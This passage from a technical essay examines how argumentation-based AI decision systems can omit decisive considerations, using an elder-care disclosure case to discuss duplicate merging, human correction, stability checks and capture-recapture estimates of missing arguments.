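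Sampling one model repeatedly can correct random omissions. A model that mentions the refusal in 70% of its argument sets will mention it at least once in five independent attempts 99.8% of the time. Repetition won't add a consideration that the model never raises, and given the similarity figures, many further samples will probably repeat earlier ones. Repeated sampling requires only more requests to the same model, so it is a sensible baseline for any system with several models or roles.

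Assigning roles to models clearly changes what they write, but it is less clear that it changes which ideas they produce. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding-based measure of variety more than tripled. The effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Assigning human viewpoints had a similarly limited effect in *Argument Collapse*.

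ARGORA's roles are fields of expertise, which may not suit ethical decisions. A cardiologist and a pharmacist could both discuss the heart medicine at length without mentioning what the mother wants. Asking a model to speak for the mother gives it a more direct reason to look for her refusal in the notes. Neither ARGORA nor the poet experiment tested such roles. A model speaking for someone might also invent objections, as an opposing model can.

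### When are two arguments the same?

More generators also produce more duplicates. Suppose all five models write the health argument, H, two write the confidentiality argument, C, and only one includes the refusal, R. With the usual scores, the merged support is 1 − 0.3⁵ = 0.998 and the merged attack is 1 − 0.4² × 0.2 = 0.968. The root ends at 0.51, so the assistant tells the daughter. The argument set covers all three considerations, but the verdict is wrong because the health argument is counted five times and the refusal, which was the hardest to find, is counted only once.

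Merging duplicates would bring the root back to 0.39, but merging distinct arguments causes the opposite error. C and R both concern the mother's wish for privacy. If the program treats them as one argument and keeps C's wording and score, the attack falls to 0.6 and the root ends at 0.55. The assistant again tells the daughter, this time because the program deleted the decisive consideration after a model had found it.

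| System | Rule for duplicates | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| MArgE, simple union | Keep every argument | Common reasons count several times |
| MArgE, semantic merging | Merge arguments from different models if their similarity exceeds a threshold | Different reasons in similar words become one |
| ARGORA, main answers | Merge only identical text, ignoring capitals | One answer in two wordings competes with itself |
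| ARGORA, other arguments | Drop a new argument if its similarity to an earlier one exceeds 0.7 | A rare reason disappears, or a paraphrase in unusual words survives |

ARGORA's filter first compares each new argument with the level above it, then with arguments already accepted under the same parent. For the first level of arguments, the level above includes the list of key elements. If that list mentions "the mother's refusal", the filter could reject R for being too similar to it. The filter also doesn't account for which side an argument is on, so it could drop an objection for repeating the words of the argument it opposes. Because the organiser assigns scores only after filtering, the program can't choose the stronger of two versions.

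A threshold of 0.7 may be too low for some embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 54% to 61% of response pairs with different ideas exceeded it. ARGORA uses another embedding model, so those percentages don't apply to it, but they show that a threshold needs testing on arguments that people have labeled as the same or different.

Jin and colleagues varied the filter's threshold on GPQA Diamond. Higher values kept more arguments and made the system slightly more accurate but much slower. With no filter, GPT-4o mini could not reliably finish because the discussion became too long. They measured accuracy and speed, so the results don't show how many distinct considerations the filter removed.

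In MArgE, merging similar arguments lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points compared with keeping them all. Duplicates may do little harm on factual questions, because when several models state the same fact, that is some evidence that it is true. Agreement between models is therefore some evidence about whether Mrs Jones refused, but not about how much her refusal matters, because a moral reason doesn't gain weight when several models generate it.

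A program could avoid both errors by grouping similar arguments without deleting any. Each group would count once, at the score of its strongest member, and a reader could split a group that combined different reasons. The program could group two arguments if the same objections would defeat both. Learning that the mother was delirious when she refused would defeat R but not C, so the two should stay separate even if their wording is similar.

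## Can people supply what the models missed?

Suppose Mrs Jones told a nurse last week that her daughter mustn't know about the heart medicine, and nobody wrote it down. A model can't find this request in Mrs Jones's notes, but the nurse can report it in one sentence. People know many local facts like this, and they can say what their own interests are, which a model has to guess.

In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) argue that people and software should share decisions because software is better at organising large amounts of information, while people are better at judging values and recognising when a formally valid conclusion is unacceptable in practice. In their example, a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition that the drug treats. A doctor adds that the patient has a contraindication, and the system recomputes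 the graph and may withdraw the recommendation.

### Editing one case

*ArgLLM-App* lets users make this kind of correction. They can add a supporter or attacker to an argument with the Add button and change an argument's base score with a slider. They can also upload PDFs for the model to draw on, or type information into a chat, and the program can turn that information into arguments automatically. The chat is convenient, but the model then decides where the information belongs and which side it supports.

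Freedman and colleagues prove that such edits never move the verdict the wrong way. Besides their result about added arguments, they show that raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength, and that raising the base score of one on the other side never increases it. Both results cover trees such as the care graph, but they compare graphs that differ only in one base score or in one new argument with one arrow. They do not establish the net effect of several edits that pull in different directions.

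The proof doesn't establish how far the verdict moves. Under DF-QuAD, a new objection has no effect if an existing objection already has a strength of 1, because the merged attack can't go any higher. An edit may also have an effect too small to change the verdict, as when the refusal the nurse adds gets a score of only 0.2.

More importantly, the proof applies only once someone has an argument to add. It guarantees that the refusal will never count in favour of telling the daughter, but it doesn't guarantee that the nurse will notice the refusal is missing.

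*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for systems that rank several options: new evidence for an option should never lower its rank. It also proposes letting users add options. The nurse could then enter "ask the mother again" as a third choice, which she can't do in *ArgLLM-App* because it handles a single yes-or-no decision.

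A user's edit may also fail to change the model's answer. In *Glassbox* (2026), a user can adjust, add or remove arguments, and the claim's strength changes immediately. But when the user submits the edits, the program sends the model a list of them and tells it either to adopt them or to justify keeping its original graph. The nurse could add the refusal, see the root's strength fall to 0.39, and still get an answer based on the old graph.

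*GroundWork* (2026) instead leaves the final decision to a person. The program stores every argument that a model proposes, but adds an argument to the graph only if the person accepts it. This can keep out manufactured objections, but a person who rejects a sound objection creates an omission.

### Correcting the rules for later cases

An edit to one family's graph doesn't carry over to the next family's, so if the generator tends to omit refusals, the nurse has to correct it every time. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, introduced ArgEval, a system designed to make corrections apply to later cases.

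ArgEval first has a model read policy documents, such as clinical guidelines, and list the options. For each option, the model writes a general graph of arguments for and against it, gives each argument a base score, and states when the argument applies. For example, one argument against brain surgery applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning.

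For each patient, a model extracts the facts that these conditions mention. The program removes the arguments that don't apply, along with everything attached to them, and DF-QuAD computes a score for each option. An expert who changes an argument in the general graph therefore changes it for every later patient to whom it applies.

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines and nine treatments. They created 360 short patient descriptions by varying age, level of functioning, tumour location, sex and the result for one tumour marker. They labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended for each patient, following rules that an oncologist had advised on and reviewed. The table shows how often each method's score fell in the range for the correct label, with the lowest and highest results for methods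 that had several versions.

| Method | With gpt-oss-20b | With Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Model scores the treatment directly | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| Adapted ArgLLM, neutral start | 86.1–86.8% | 83.7–86.2% |
| Adapted ArgLLM, model's own starting score | 84.3–84.4% | 82.2–84.2% |
| ArgEval, neutral start | 69.1–84.9% | 78.9–88.2% |
| ArgEval, model's own starting score | 44.3–69.2% | 62.8–76.9% |

The best version of ArgEval came first overall, and even the version that generated the most text produced less than half as much as direct scoring. But ArgEval's accuracy varied widely between versions, probably because any flaw in a general graph affects every patient. The accuracy measure is also lenient, because the ranges for the three labels overlap and a score of exactly 0.5 seems to fit all of them.

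Dejl and colleagues then took a version with moderate accuracy and corrected it after looking at its results for one patient. It had ranked surgery and high-dose radiotherapy, both unsuitable, above a chemotherapy drug that could have helped. The graph for radiotherapy contained the right objections, but four supporting arguments outweighed them, so the researchers raised the objections' scores and lowered those of the supporting arguments. The graph for surgery also contained the right objections, but the model hadn't applied them to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, so the researchers clarified the definitions it used to extract facts.

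These changes raised the share of matching labels from 80.1% to 87.8% across all 360 patients, which is about 250 more correct labels out of 3,240. One correction can therefore improve many later decisions. This was easier in the test than it might be in a hospital, because a third of the patients had a tumour in the thalamus. The corrected version also only did as well as asking the same model directly. The researchers reweighed and clarified what the model had written but added no arguments, so the experiment doesn't show whether experts would supply what the model had left out.

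A correction for one case can also cause an error in another. Suppose the nurse adds the refusal to a general graph about disclosure, so that it counts with a score of 0.8 for every mother who has refused. This gives the right verdict for the Joneses. In a third household, the mother refused while delirious, and a complete graph would put the root at 0.53, in favour of telling. The program got this case right when it had only the health argument, H, and the confidentiality argument, C. With the refusal added, the root falls to 0.39 and the assistant wrongly keeps quiet until somebody also adds the point about delirium.

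ArgEval can also miss facts in a case because the model extracts only those included in the general graphs. If no condition in the graphs covers a refusal, the program ignores one even when it is recorded in the notes. General graphs suit considerations that recur, but someone still has to add a fact that is specific to one family.

### Using reasons people have already given

A system can also take its arguments from texts people have written. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) retrieves five or ten passages about a claim and treats each as an argument. A model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, then identifies which of the relevant ones support or contradict one another. Every argument starts with a score of 0.5, so the model doesn't grade them.

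With passages from Wikipedia, ArgRAG was right about health claims 83.5% to 89.8% of the time, compared with 82.6% to 84.0% for the same models without passages. With passages from Reddit, it was right about political claims 80.1% to 81.3% of the time, compared with 72.5% to 77.1% without passages. Other methods that gave the models retrieved passages mostly did worse than using no passages, so the benefit depended on how the system handled irrelevant and conflicting texts.

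Retrieval can cause omissions at two points. As Zhu and colleagues note, search programs typically favour passages that resemble the claim in wording or meaning, which may not be the ones that matter most. The model may then label an important passage irrelevant, and the program deletes it. Zhu and colleagues describe two corrections users can make, changing a passage's score or its side, but both require the passage to be in the graph already. Wikipedia may explain medical confidentiality, but it doesn't record what Mrs Jones wants.

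The people affected can state their own reasons. Jiminy, the smart-home adviser, works from norms that its stakeholders supplied beforehand. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) suggests drawing reasons out through questions. In the paper's example, an assistant offers a user beach holidays in Dubai and Miami, and the user picks Miami. When the assistant asks why, the user cites Amnesty International on unethical labour practices in Dubai. The assistant learns much more from this reason than from the choice alone, and can use it in later decisions.

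Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want such dialogues to come with a proof that a claim succeeds exactly when it follows from what the participants believe. The proof would assume that participants are honest and put forward everything the rules allow. The researchers consider this assumption reasonable when everyone cooperates, but an honest, cooperative person can still forget something.

### Do people notice a gap?

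ArgLLMs and ArgEval leave user studies to future work. The closest evidence on whether people add arguments or only adjust them comes from *MeetMap* (2025), which tested two ways of mapping a discussion during online meetings. In one, people built the map from AI-written points. In the other, the AI built the map and people could edit it.

With the AI-made map, people created less and reviewed more, for example by rewording points, changing links or deleting them. One participant hesitated to add anything because it wasn't clear what the AI would add next. People who built their own map checked each of the AI's points before using it, and six of the 20 participants said this involvement made them more critical of the AI's output. Only two participants pointed out inaccurate content in the AI-made map. Participants were following a live conversation at the time, so a nurse with a few quiet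 minutes might do better.

A partial set of arguments can also feel complete. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) had 1,261 people read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommend whether it should merge with another school. Some read three arguments for merging and three for staying separate, while others read only the three for one side.

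People who had read only one side felt just as competent to decide as people who had read both, and were just as sure that their information was adequate. They were also more confident in their recommendation, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65. About 55% of those who read both sides recommended merging, compared with roughly 88% of those who read only the case for merging and 23% of those who read only the case for staying separate. When Gehlbach and colleagues showed some of the people who had read one side the arguments they had missed, most kept their first recommendation, though their confidence fell slightly.

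These readers knew only what the article told them about the school. A nurse who heard Mrs Jones refuse may notice at once that the model's argument omits the refusal. The experiment's findings apply better to a supervisor who approves verdicts about families they have never met. A warning might help the supervisor, since *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* cites evidence that people are less likely to overlook missing information when something alerts them to it.

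*ArguMentor* (2024) tested a system that presents opposing perspectives, and people wrote about 150% more counter-arguments with it than without it. But some of these may have restated the system's ideas, and a count can't show whether people added anything the system had missed.

### Reasons against one's own view

When people write arguments themselves, they tend to favour their own side, which psychologists call *myside bias*. The psychologist David Perkins and his colleagues studied this in the 1980s and early 1990s by asking people about public questions, such as whether a deposit on bottles would reduce litter. People gave far more reasons for their own view than against it. Those with higher intelligence scores gave more reasons for their own side, but no more for the other side. Later work by Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak also found that higher intelligence does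 little to reduce the bias.

Perkins's participants could think of more opposing reasons when the researchers pressed them, so part of the problem was that they hadn't looked. The same seems true of models, which include points in a list that they leave out of an essay. If the nurse is asked on a form for her opinion and her reasons, she will probably give a one-sided set. It would be better to ask her separately for reasons to tell the daughter and reasons to keep quiet.

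Expertise doesn't solve the problem either, since the philosophers' checklists in MoReBench left out considerations that models found. People may also hold back an argument because it would help the other side.

### When the model has influenced the reviewer

People who check a model's arguments may come to share its outlook. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, set up two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one from overall consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the models before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged the dilemmas alone again. The researchers used the answers to estimate how strongly each person was inclined to follow moral rules and, separately, to maximise overall benefit.

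People who talked to the rule-based model became more inclined to follow rules, and people who talked to the other model became more inclined to weigh consequences. Both effects were still present two weeks later, although the shift toward rules had weakened.

The second experiment, with 274 people, looked for effects beyond the dilemmas. The rule-based model made people more inclined to follow rules, and this change was linked to less support for nearly all of 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. Neither model had argued for or against any policy. The consequence-based model had no comparable effect on views of the policies.

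Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that people who follow rules avoid actions that might violate a value, even when acting could do more good. If this is right, a nurse who regularly discusses cases with a model that reasons from rules might become more reluctant to tell relatives anything, and might not object when a set of arguments leaves out a risk to someone's health. Nobody has tested this prediction. The researchers instructed their models to reason from one kind of principle, which an ordinary argument generator may do less consistently. They also measured people's judgements, not the arguments people noticed or wrote.

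### People who cannot take part

Some people affected by a decision can't contribute to it. A delirious patient can't state her wishes reliably, and a small child can't write an argument about treatment. In the care case, even asking the daughter whether she would want to know about the medicine would reveal that there is something to know.

Absence is harmful under DF-QuAD because the method adds up the arguments of everyone who takes part. If two sons and a neighbour each write the health argument, it counts three times and the assistant tells the daughter, even with Mrs Jones's refusal in the graph. Grouping the duplicates corrects this. But if Mrs Jones is too ill to speak and nobody mentions her refusal, the assistant tells the daughter even after grouping.

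A designer can unintentionally leave out the patient's wishes. Dejl and colleagues worked with a medical expert to develop three questions that guided the model's arguments in one version of ArgEval. The questions cover contraindications, evidence of benefit and better alternatives, but not what the patient wants. The 360 patient descriptions don't mention anyone's wishes either. This may be reasonable for a tool that suggests treatments to a doctor, who can still ask the patient, but it would be a serious omission in a system that made the decision itself.

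Someone else can speak for an absent person, but the argument set should then record who is speaking and how they know. A nurse who says "She refused last week" is reporting what she heard, while a son who says "She would want her daughter to know" is guessing, and he has a reason to guess that way if he hopes to share the burden of care. A statement the mother wrote while she was well would be better evidence than either, if it covers the present situation.

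### Asking people first

People meant to supply what a model missed should write their arguments before they see the model's. Suppose the model misses the refusal in 30% of cases, and a nurse who writes her own list also misses it in 30%. If their misses are independent, the refusal is absent from both lists in only 9% of cases. If she instead reads the model's list first and notices a missing refusal one time in ten, it is still missing in 27% of cases. These rates are invented, and none of the studies above compared the two orders by counting the considerations that reached the argument set. Still, the MeetMap results and models' influence on people's moral judgements are both reasons to ask people first.

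The model should also write its arguments without seeing the nurse's, because models tend to adopt a user's view. The program can then combine the two lists, record who contributed each argument, and group those that make the same point. The nurse and the model should respond to each other's arguments only after this. The nurse may learn of an objection she hadn't considered, and the model can prompt her to explain a reason she stated too briefly. She should be able to set or challenge the scores of her own arguments, since a scorer that is biased toward model-written text might score a plain sentence about what Mrs Jones said too low.

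Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether inspecting and correcting a model's arguments might take longer than working without the model. To save time on routine decisions, a hospital could ask the nurse only whether the patient has said anything about the decision that isn't in the notes, before showing her anything.

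## How can a verdict show that arguments may be missing?

The care assistant's graph gives 0.55 for both the Smiths and the Joneses, even though it omits a refusal only in the Jones case. Before anyone acts on that number, the program should warn the nurse if one more argument could change the result. It can do this most directly for arguments that someone has thought of but nobody has confirmed.

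### Arguments that may or may not exist

An *incomplete argumentation framework* is a graph like Dung's in which some arguments or attacks are marked as uncertain. A *completion* is any ordinary graph the program can make from the framework by deciding whether each uncertain item is present.

Suppose the argument "tell her" (T) is certain. The nurse hasn't yet checked whether the mother refused permission (R) or whether she was delirious at the time (L). R would attack T, and L would attack R. The two uncertain arguments allow four completions, which the program evaluates with the grounded semantics.

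| Arguments present | Arguments accepted | Does the program accept T? |
|---|---|---|
| T | T | Yes |
| T and L | T and L | Yes |
| T and R | R | No |
| T, R and L | T and L | Yes |

An argument is *possibly accepted* if the program accepts it in at least one completion, and *necessarily accepted* if the program accepts it in all of them. T is possibly but not necessarily accepted, because the program accepts it in three of the four completions. The framework contains no probabilities, so this does not mean there is a 75% chance that telling her is right.

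A result is *stable* if no allowed addition changes it. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* shows that an argument's status is stable when the argument is either necessarily accepted or not possibly accepted. T is neither, so the advice to tell the daughter is not stable yet.

The program can also work out which questions to ask. Odekerken, Borg and Bex (2024), in *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks*, call an uncertain item relevant if settling it could help make the result stable. If the nurse learns either that the mother never refused or that the mother was delirious all week, T is stably accepted and the other question no longer matters. T is stably rejected only if the nurse learns that the mother refused and was not delirious.

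Attacks can be uncertain too. The staff may agree that the mother refused and that she had a fever, but disagree about whether the fever undermines the refusal. The program then computes the verdict with and without that attack. If the verdict changes, the staff know that their disagreement matters.

The same check works for graded arguments. Additions to a tree like the care graph move its score in a predictable direction, so two calculations give the lowest and highest possible scores. One includes every possible addition against the claim and none in its favour, and the other does the reverse. With R and L uncertain, the root's score lies between 0.39 and 0.55, so the verdict could go either way.

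### How hard is the calculation?

Mailly (2020) notes in *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* that a framework with n uncertain arguments and attacks has at most 2ⁿ completions. Ten uncertain items allow up to 1,024 completions, which a computer can check in full, while forty allow up to about a trillion.

Under the grounded semantics, evaluating a single completion is fast. A completion with the opposite result proves that a verdict is unstable and can be verified quickly, but finding one may take a long time. Checking stability is coNP-complete and deciding whether an item is relevant is NP-complete, so no known method for either problem is guaranteed to stay fast as graphs grow. Both problems are harder still under some other semantics.

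These are worst cases, and Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues (2021) found in *Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* that programs built on general logic solvers performed well enough to be practical. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* also describes a fast approximation, developed for reports of online fraud. The approximation never classifies an unstable result as stable, but it misses some stable ones, so its errors lead to unnecessary questions rather than premature verdicts.

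The more serious limit is that someone must list every possible addition. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* assumes a fixed, finite "argumentation universe" that contains every argument anyone could add. If nobody thought to list the refusal, the framework would contain only T, and the program would report that the advice to tell the daughter is stable.

The designer cannot solve this by adding a blank entry, an unspecified objection X that attacks T. Nothing attacks X, so the program rejects T in every completion that contains X. Every recommendation to act would then be unstable, so the warning would no longer distinguish doubtful cases from clear ones.

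### Estimating how many arguments are missing

Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many animals live in a forest without seeing them all. In *capture-recapture*, they catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that if every animal is equally likely to be caught, the tagged share of the second group should be close to the tagged share of the whole population.

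For arguments, the two groups are lists from two generators. Suppose one generator finds 12 considerations, another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The first list contains 80% of the second, so it presumably contains about 80% of all the considerations. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The generators together found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14, so an estimated one is missing.

This estimate assumes that the generators miss considerations independently. Suppose the case has 20 considerations, five of which neither generator ever raises. The first finds 12 of the other 15, and the second finds 10. If their misses among those 15 are independent, the lists will share about 15 × 12/15 × 10/15 = 8 considerations. The counts are the same as before, so the estimate is still 15, but the combined lists are missing six considerations instead of one.

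Language models probably violate this assumption. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured the effect of shared gaps where the true total was known. Two logs recorded the actions of software agents, and the same outages damaged both. When the estimate used only those two logs, its interval contained the true total in just 10 of 277 runs, and it was on average about 54 actions too low, out of a true total of 316 to 353. When Theodoro added a different kind of record, the final state of the system, a related method succeeded in 269 of the 277 runs. Another 23 runs were excluded for technical faults, and counting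 them as failures makes the success rate 269 of 300.

In the care case, this is a reason to compare a model's list with the nurse's instead of another model's. But Theodoro's method also requires the final state to reveal actions missing from both logs about as often as it reveals other actions. When simulated losses broke this condition, the estimates could fail badly with no sign of it in the output. A nurse who tends to overlook the same things as the model would cause the same failure.

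The estimate also depends on how strictly a reviewer decides that two arguments are the same. If a strict reviewer finds only 6 matches between the lists of 12 and 10, the estimated total is 20 arguments, of which the lists contain 16. If a lenient reviewer finds 9 matches, the estimated total is about 13, and the lists already contain 13. The estimated number of missing arguments falls from four to almost none, although the lists are the same.

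### Estimates on language-model output

Researchers have used related methods on text from a single model. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, repeatedly asked models to list mathematical theorems or human diseases. They removed invalid answers, merged different names for the same item, and counted how often each item appeared. When many items appear only once or twice, many others have probably not appeared yet. The researchers estimated from these counts that the answers typically included 20% to 50% of the relevant knowledge stored in the models.

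Their results also show why exhausting one generator is not enough. Qwen2.5 7B named 763 diseases and was estimated to have no more to add, but the database that Li and colleagues used to check the answers contains 11,872. Repeated requests can show that a model has no new arguments about telling the daughter, but not that it has produced all the relevant ones.

The estimate can also change with the prompt. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) estimated that GPT-4 could produce about 3,700 distinct product ideas with a basic prompt and 4,700 when told to reason step by step. Theodoro mentions two uses closer to checking arguments. One is estimating how many findings a set of model-run security audits has missed. The other is counting errors in labelled data with several model judges, but the intervals were too wide to improve on a simple count.

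Invented objections are a further problem for arguments. Li and colleagues could check a theorem against reference works, but no database lists the valid considerations in Mrs Jones's case. If a generator makes up a different weak objection each time, the number of rare items grows and the estimate rises, even if nothing important is missing.

Even an accurate count of missing considerations would not show how important they are. If one is missing, it may be the refusal or the price of the medicine. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, where they searched for short instructions that improve a model's performance. They estimated how many useful instructions remained undiscovered and how much those would add, and their predictions held up well for the next eight. But they could not rule out an undiscovered instruction with an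 unusually large effect, and their attempt to model such cases failed. They also note that the estimate covers only what their own search methods could have found.

### Withholding a known consideration

A direct test asks how often a generator misses a consideration that people already know to be decisive. It would have five steps:

1. People write a full argument set for each case, and the program computes the verdict.
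2. The program removes one consideration at a time and recomputes. If the verdict changes, that consideration is decisive for the rest of the set.
3. The generator receives the facts of the case, including irrelevant ones, but not the human arguments.
4. People check whether the generator's set contains the decisive consideration.
5. If it does not, the program adds the human version, with its score, and recomputes the verdict.

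The test measures how often the generator supplies the decisive consideration and how often its absence changes the verdict. Suppose the generator supplies it in 150 of 200 cases (75%), and adding it changes the verdict in 30 of the other 50 (15% of all cases). In the remaining 20 cases, the omission doesn't affect the verdict, perhaps because the generator found another reason for the same answer.

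The fifth step has to use the generator's own set of arguments, because a consideration that is decisive among the human arguments may not be decisive there. Adding it can make a correct verdict wrong if the reply to it is also missing, so the tester should compare the verdicts before and after the addition with the verdict from the full human set. The scores of all other arguments should stay fixed, so that any change in the verdict comes only from the added consideration.

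Each case also needs a matching case without the decisive fact. A generator that always writes "she may have refused" would do perfectly on the Jones case, but the tester would notice on the Smith case that the objection has no basis in the notes.

*MoReBench* could supply some of the material. It gives about a third of its criteria the highest weight, "critically important", and keeps half of its dilemmas private, which reduces the risk that models have seen them in training. But people would have to turn the criteria into arguments and find out which arguments are decisive. They should also check the matches themselves, since the benchmark's automatic judge scored only about 76 out of 100 for agreement with human experts.

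Zhu and Lazar's comparison of models' lists with the philosophers' resembles the third and fourth steps, but it doesn't use verdicts. They note that fine-tuning strongly affects which considerations a model includes in an answer, so a hospital would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

### Reversing the question

Unlike the withheld-consideration test, a *swap test* needs no human lists, only a second request. The program prompts the generator for arguments about whether to tell the daughter and then, in a fresh conversation, for arguments about whether to keep the matter from her. An argument for one should appear as an argument against the other, so the two sets should contain the same considerations.

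Suppose the first request produces the health argument, H, and the confidentiality argument, C, while the second produces H, C and the refusal, R. The first set omitted R, and the program found it without a list of arguments written by people. It can then pool the two sets, merge duplicates and recompute the verdict. If the two original sets lead to different actions, the user should know that the verdict depended on the wording of the request.

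A model's arguments also vary between runs of the same question, so the tester needs a baseline. If two runs of the original question share 80% of their considerations and the reversed question shares 78% with them, the framing has little effect. If that second overlap is only 50%, the framing matters. The tester should also count the arguments on each side. If the generator writes more arguments for whichever action the question names, the wording is affecting its output. If it writes more for telling under both wordings, it may be biased towards telling, or there may be more reasons to tell.

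The swap test can't find a consideration that the generator omits under both wordings. Applying a capture-recapture estimate to the two sets would not solve this, because the same model's blind spots affect both.

### What to tell the user

A verdict could come with a short report on the argument set. Before anyone has mentioned the refusal, the report for the Jones household might contain the following.

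| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Tell the daughter |
| Sources | One model wrote both arguments from the mother's notes. Nobody who knows her has contributed. |
| Values with no argument | The mother's autonomy |
| Unconfirmed facts that could change the verdict | Whether she has refused permission |
| Weakest addition that would change the verdict | A minor objection to the health argument |

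For the third row, the program compares the arguments with a prepared list of values, such as the duties that designers gave the elder-care robot. This can reveal a gap without identifying the missing argument. But even a vague sentence about respecting the mother's wishes would remove autonomy from the row, so the report should show the argument that covers each value.

To calculate the last row, the program tries a new argument in every possible position and finds the lowest score that changes the verdict. Measures of contribution, such as those in *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025), instead concern arguments already in the graph. When the root starts at 0.5, a new argument placed directly on the losing side must score more than (s − a)/(1 − a), where s is the merged strength of the winning side and a is that of the losing side.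 With only H and C in the graph, this threshold is 0.25, as before. An objection to H needs a score of only just over 0.14 to lower H from 0.7 to below C's 0.6.

| Argument set | Verdict | Weakest single addition that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| H and C | Tell | An objection to H, about 0.14 |
| H, C and R | Don't tell | An objection to R, about 0.69 |
| Three reasons to call an ambulance, none against | Call | An objection to calling, about 0.99 |

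A low figure means that even a weak objection would overturn the verdict, but such an objection may not exist, and in the Smiths' case it doesn't. A high figure offers limited reassurance, because several objections that are each too weak to overturn the verdict alone could do so together. Three objections of 0.8 each would be enough to stop the ambulance.

The report should not include a completeness percentage from capture-recapture. A user who reads "14 of an estimated 15 considerations found" will probably feel reassured, but shared blind spots make the list look more complete than it is. "At least 14 considerations" is less informative but true if all 14 are genuine and distinct.

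### When to refer the case to a person

The Netherlands Police already use a referral rule based on stability, which Odekerken describes in *Justification, Stability and Relevance for Transparent and Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support*. The system gives initial advice and checks whether any uncertain information could change it. If not, the advice is final. Otherwise the system lists the uncertainties worth investigating, a human analyst looks into them, and the process repeats until the advice is stable or the analyst stops. One of the two police applications helps people decide whether to report online fraud, and the other classifies suspicious web shops.

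Stability covers only the listed possibilities, so an ethical decision needs further conditions. The care assistant could also refer a case when the swap test produces different verdicts, when an important value has no argument, or when the weakest addition falls below a set threshold.

A threshold of 0.5 would refer the graph with only H and C, but not the one with H, C and R. It would miss the household where the mother refused while delirious, because the missing argument there scores 0.9. Designers could use the withheld-consideration test to choose the threshold, by recording the strength of the decisive considerations that the generator missed. A higher threshold catches more errors but sends more cases to the nurse.

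The harm that waiting could do also matters. If the assistant keeps quiet until the nurse is free, it can still tell the daughter later, but it can't take the information back once it has told her. An unconscious patient can't wait, so the assistant should call the ambulance before any review.

With H and C alone, the program would refer both the Smiths and the Joneses, because it still can't distinguish them. The nurse then has to ask one question per family. Mrs Smith has not refused, so the assistant tells her daughter. Mrs Jones has refused, so the nurse adds R and the assistant keeps quiet.
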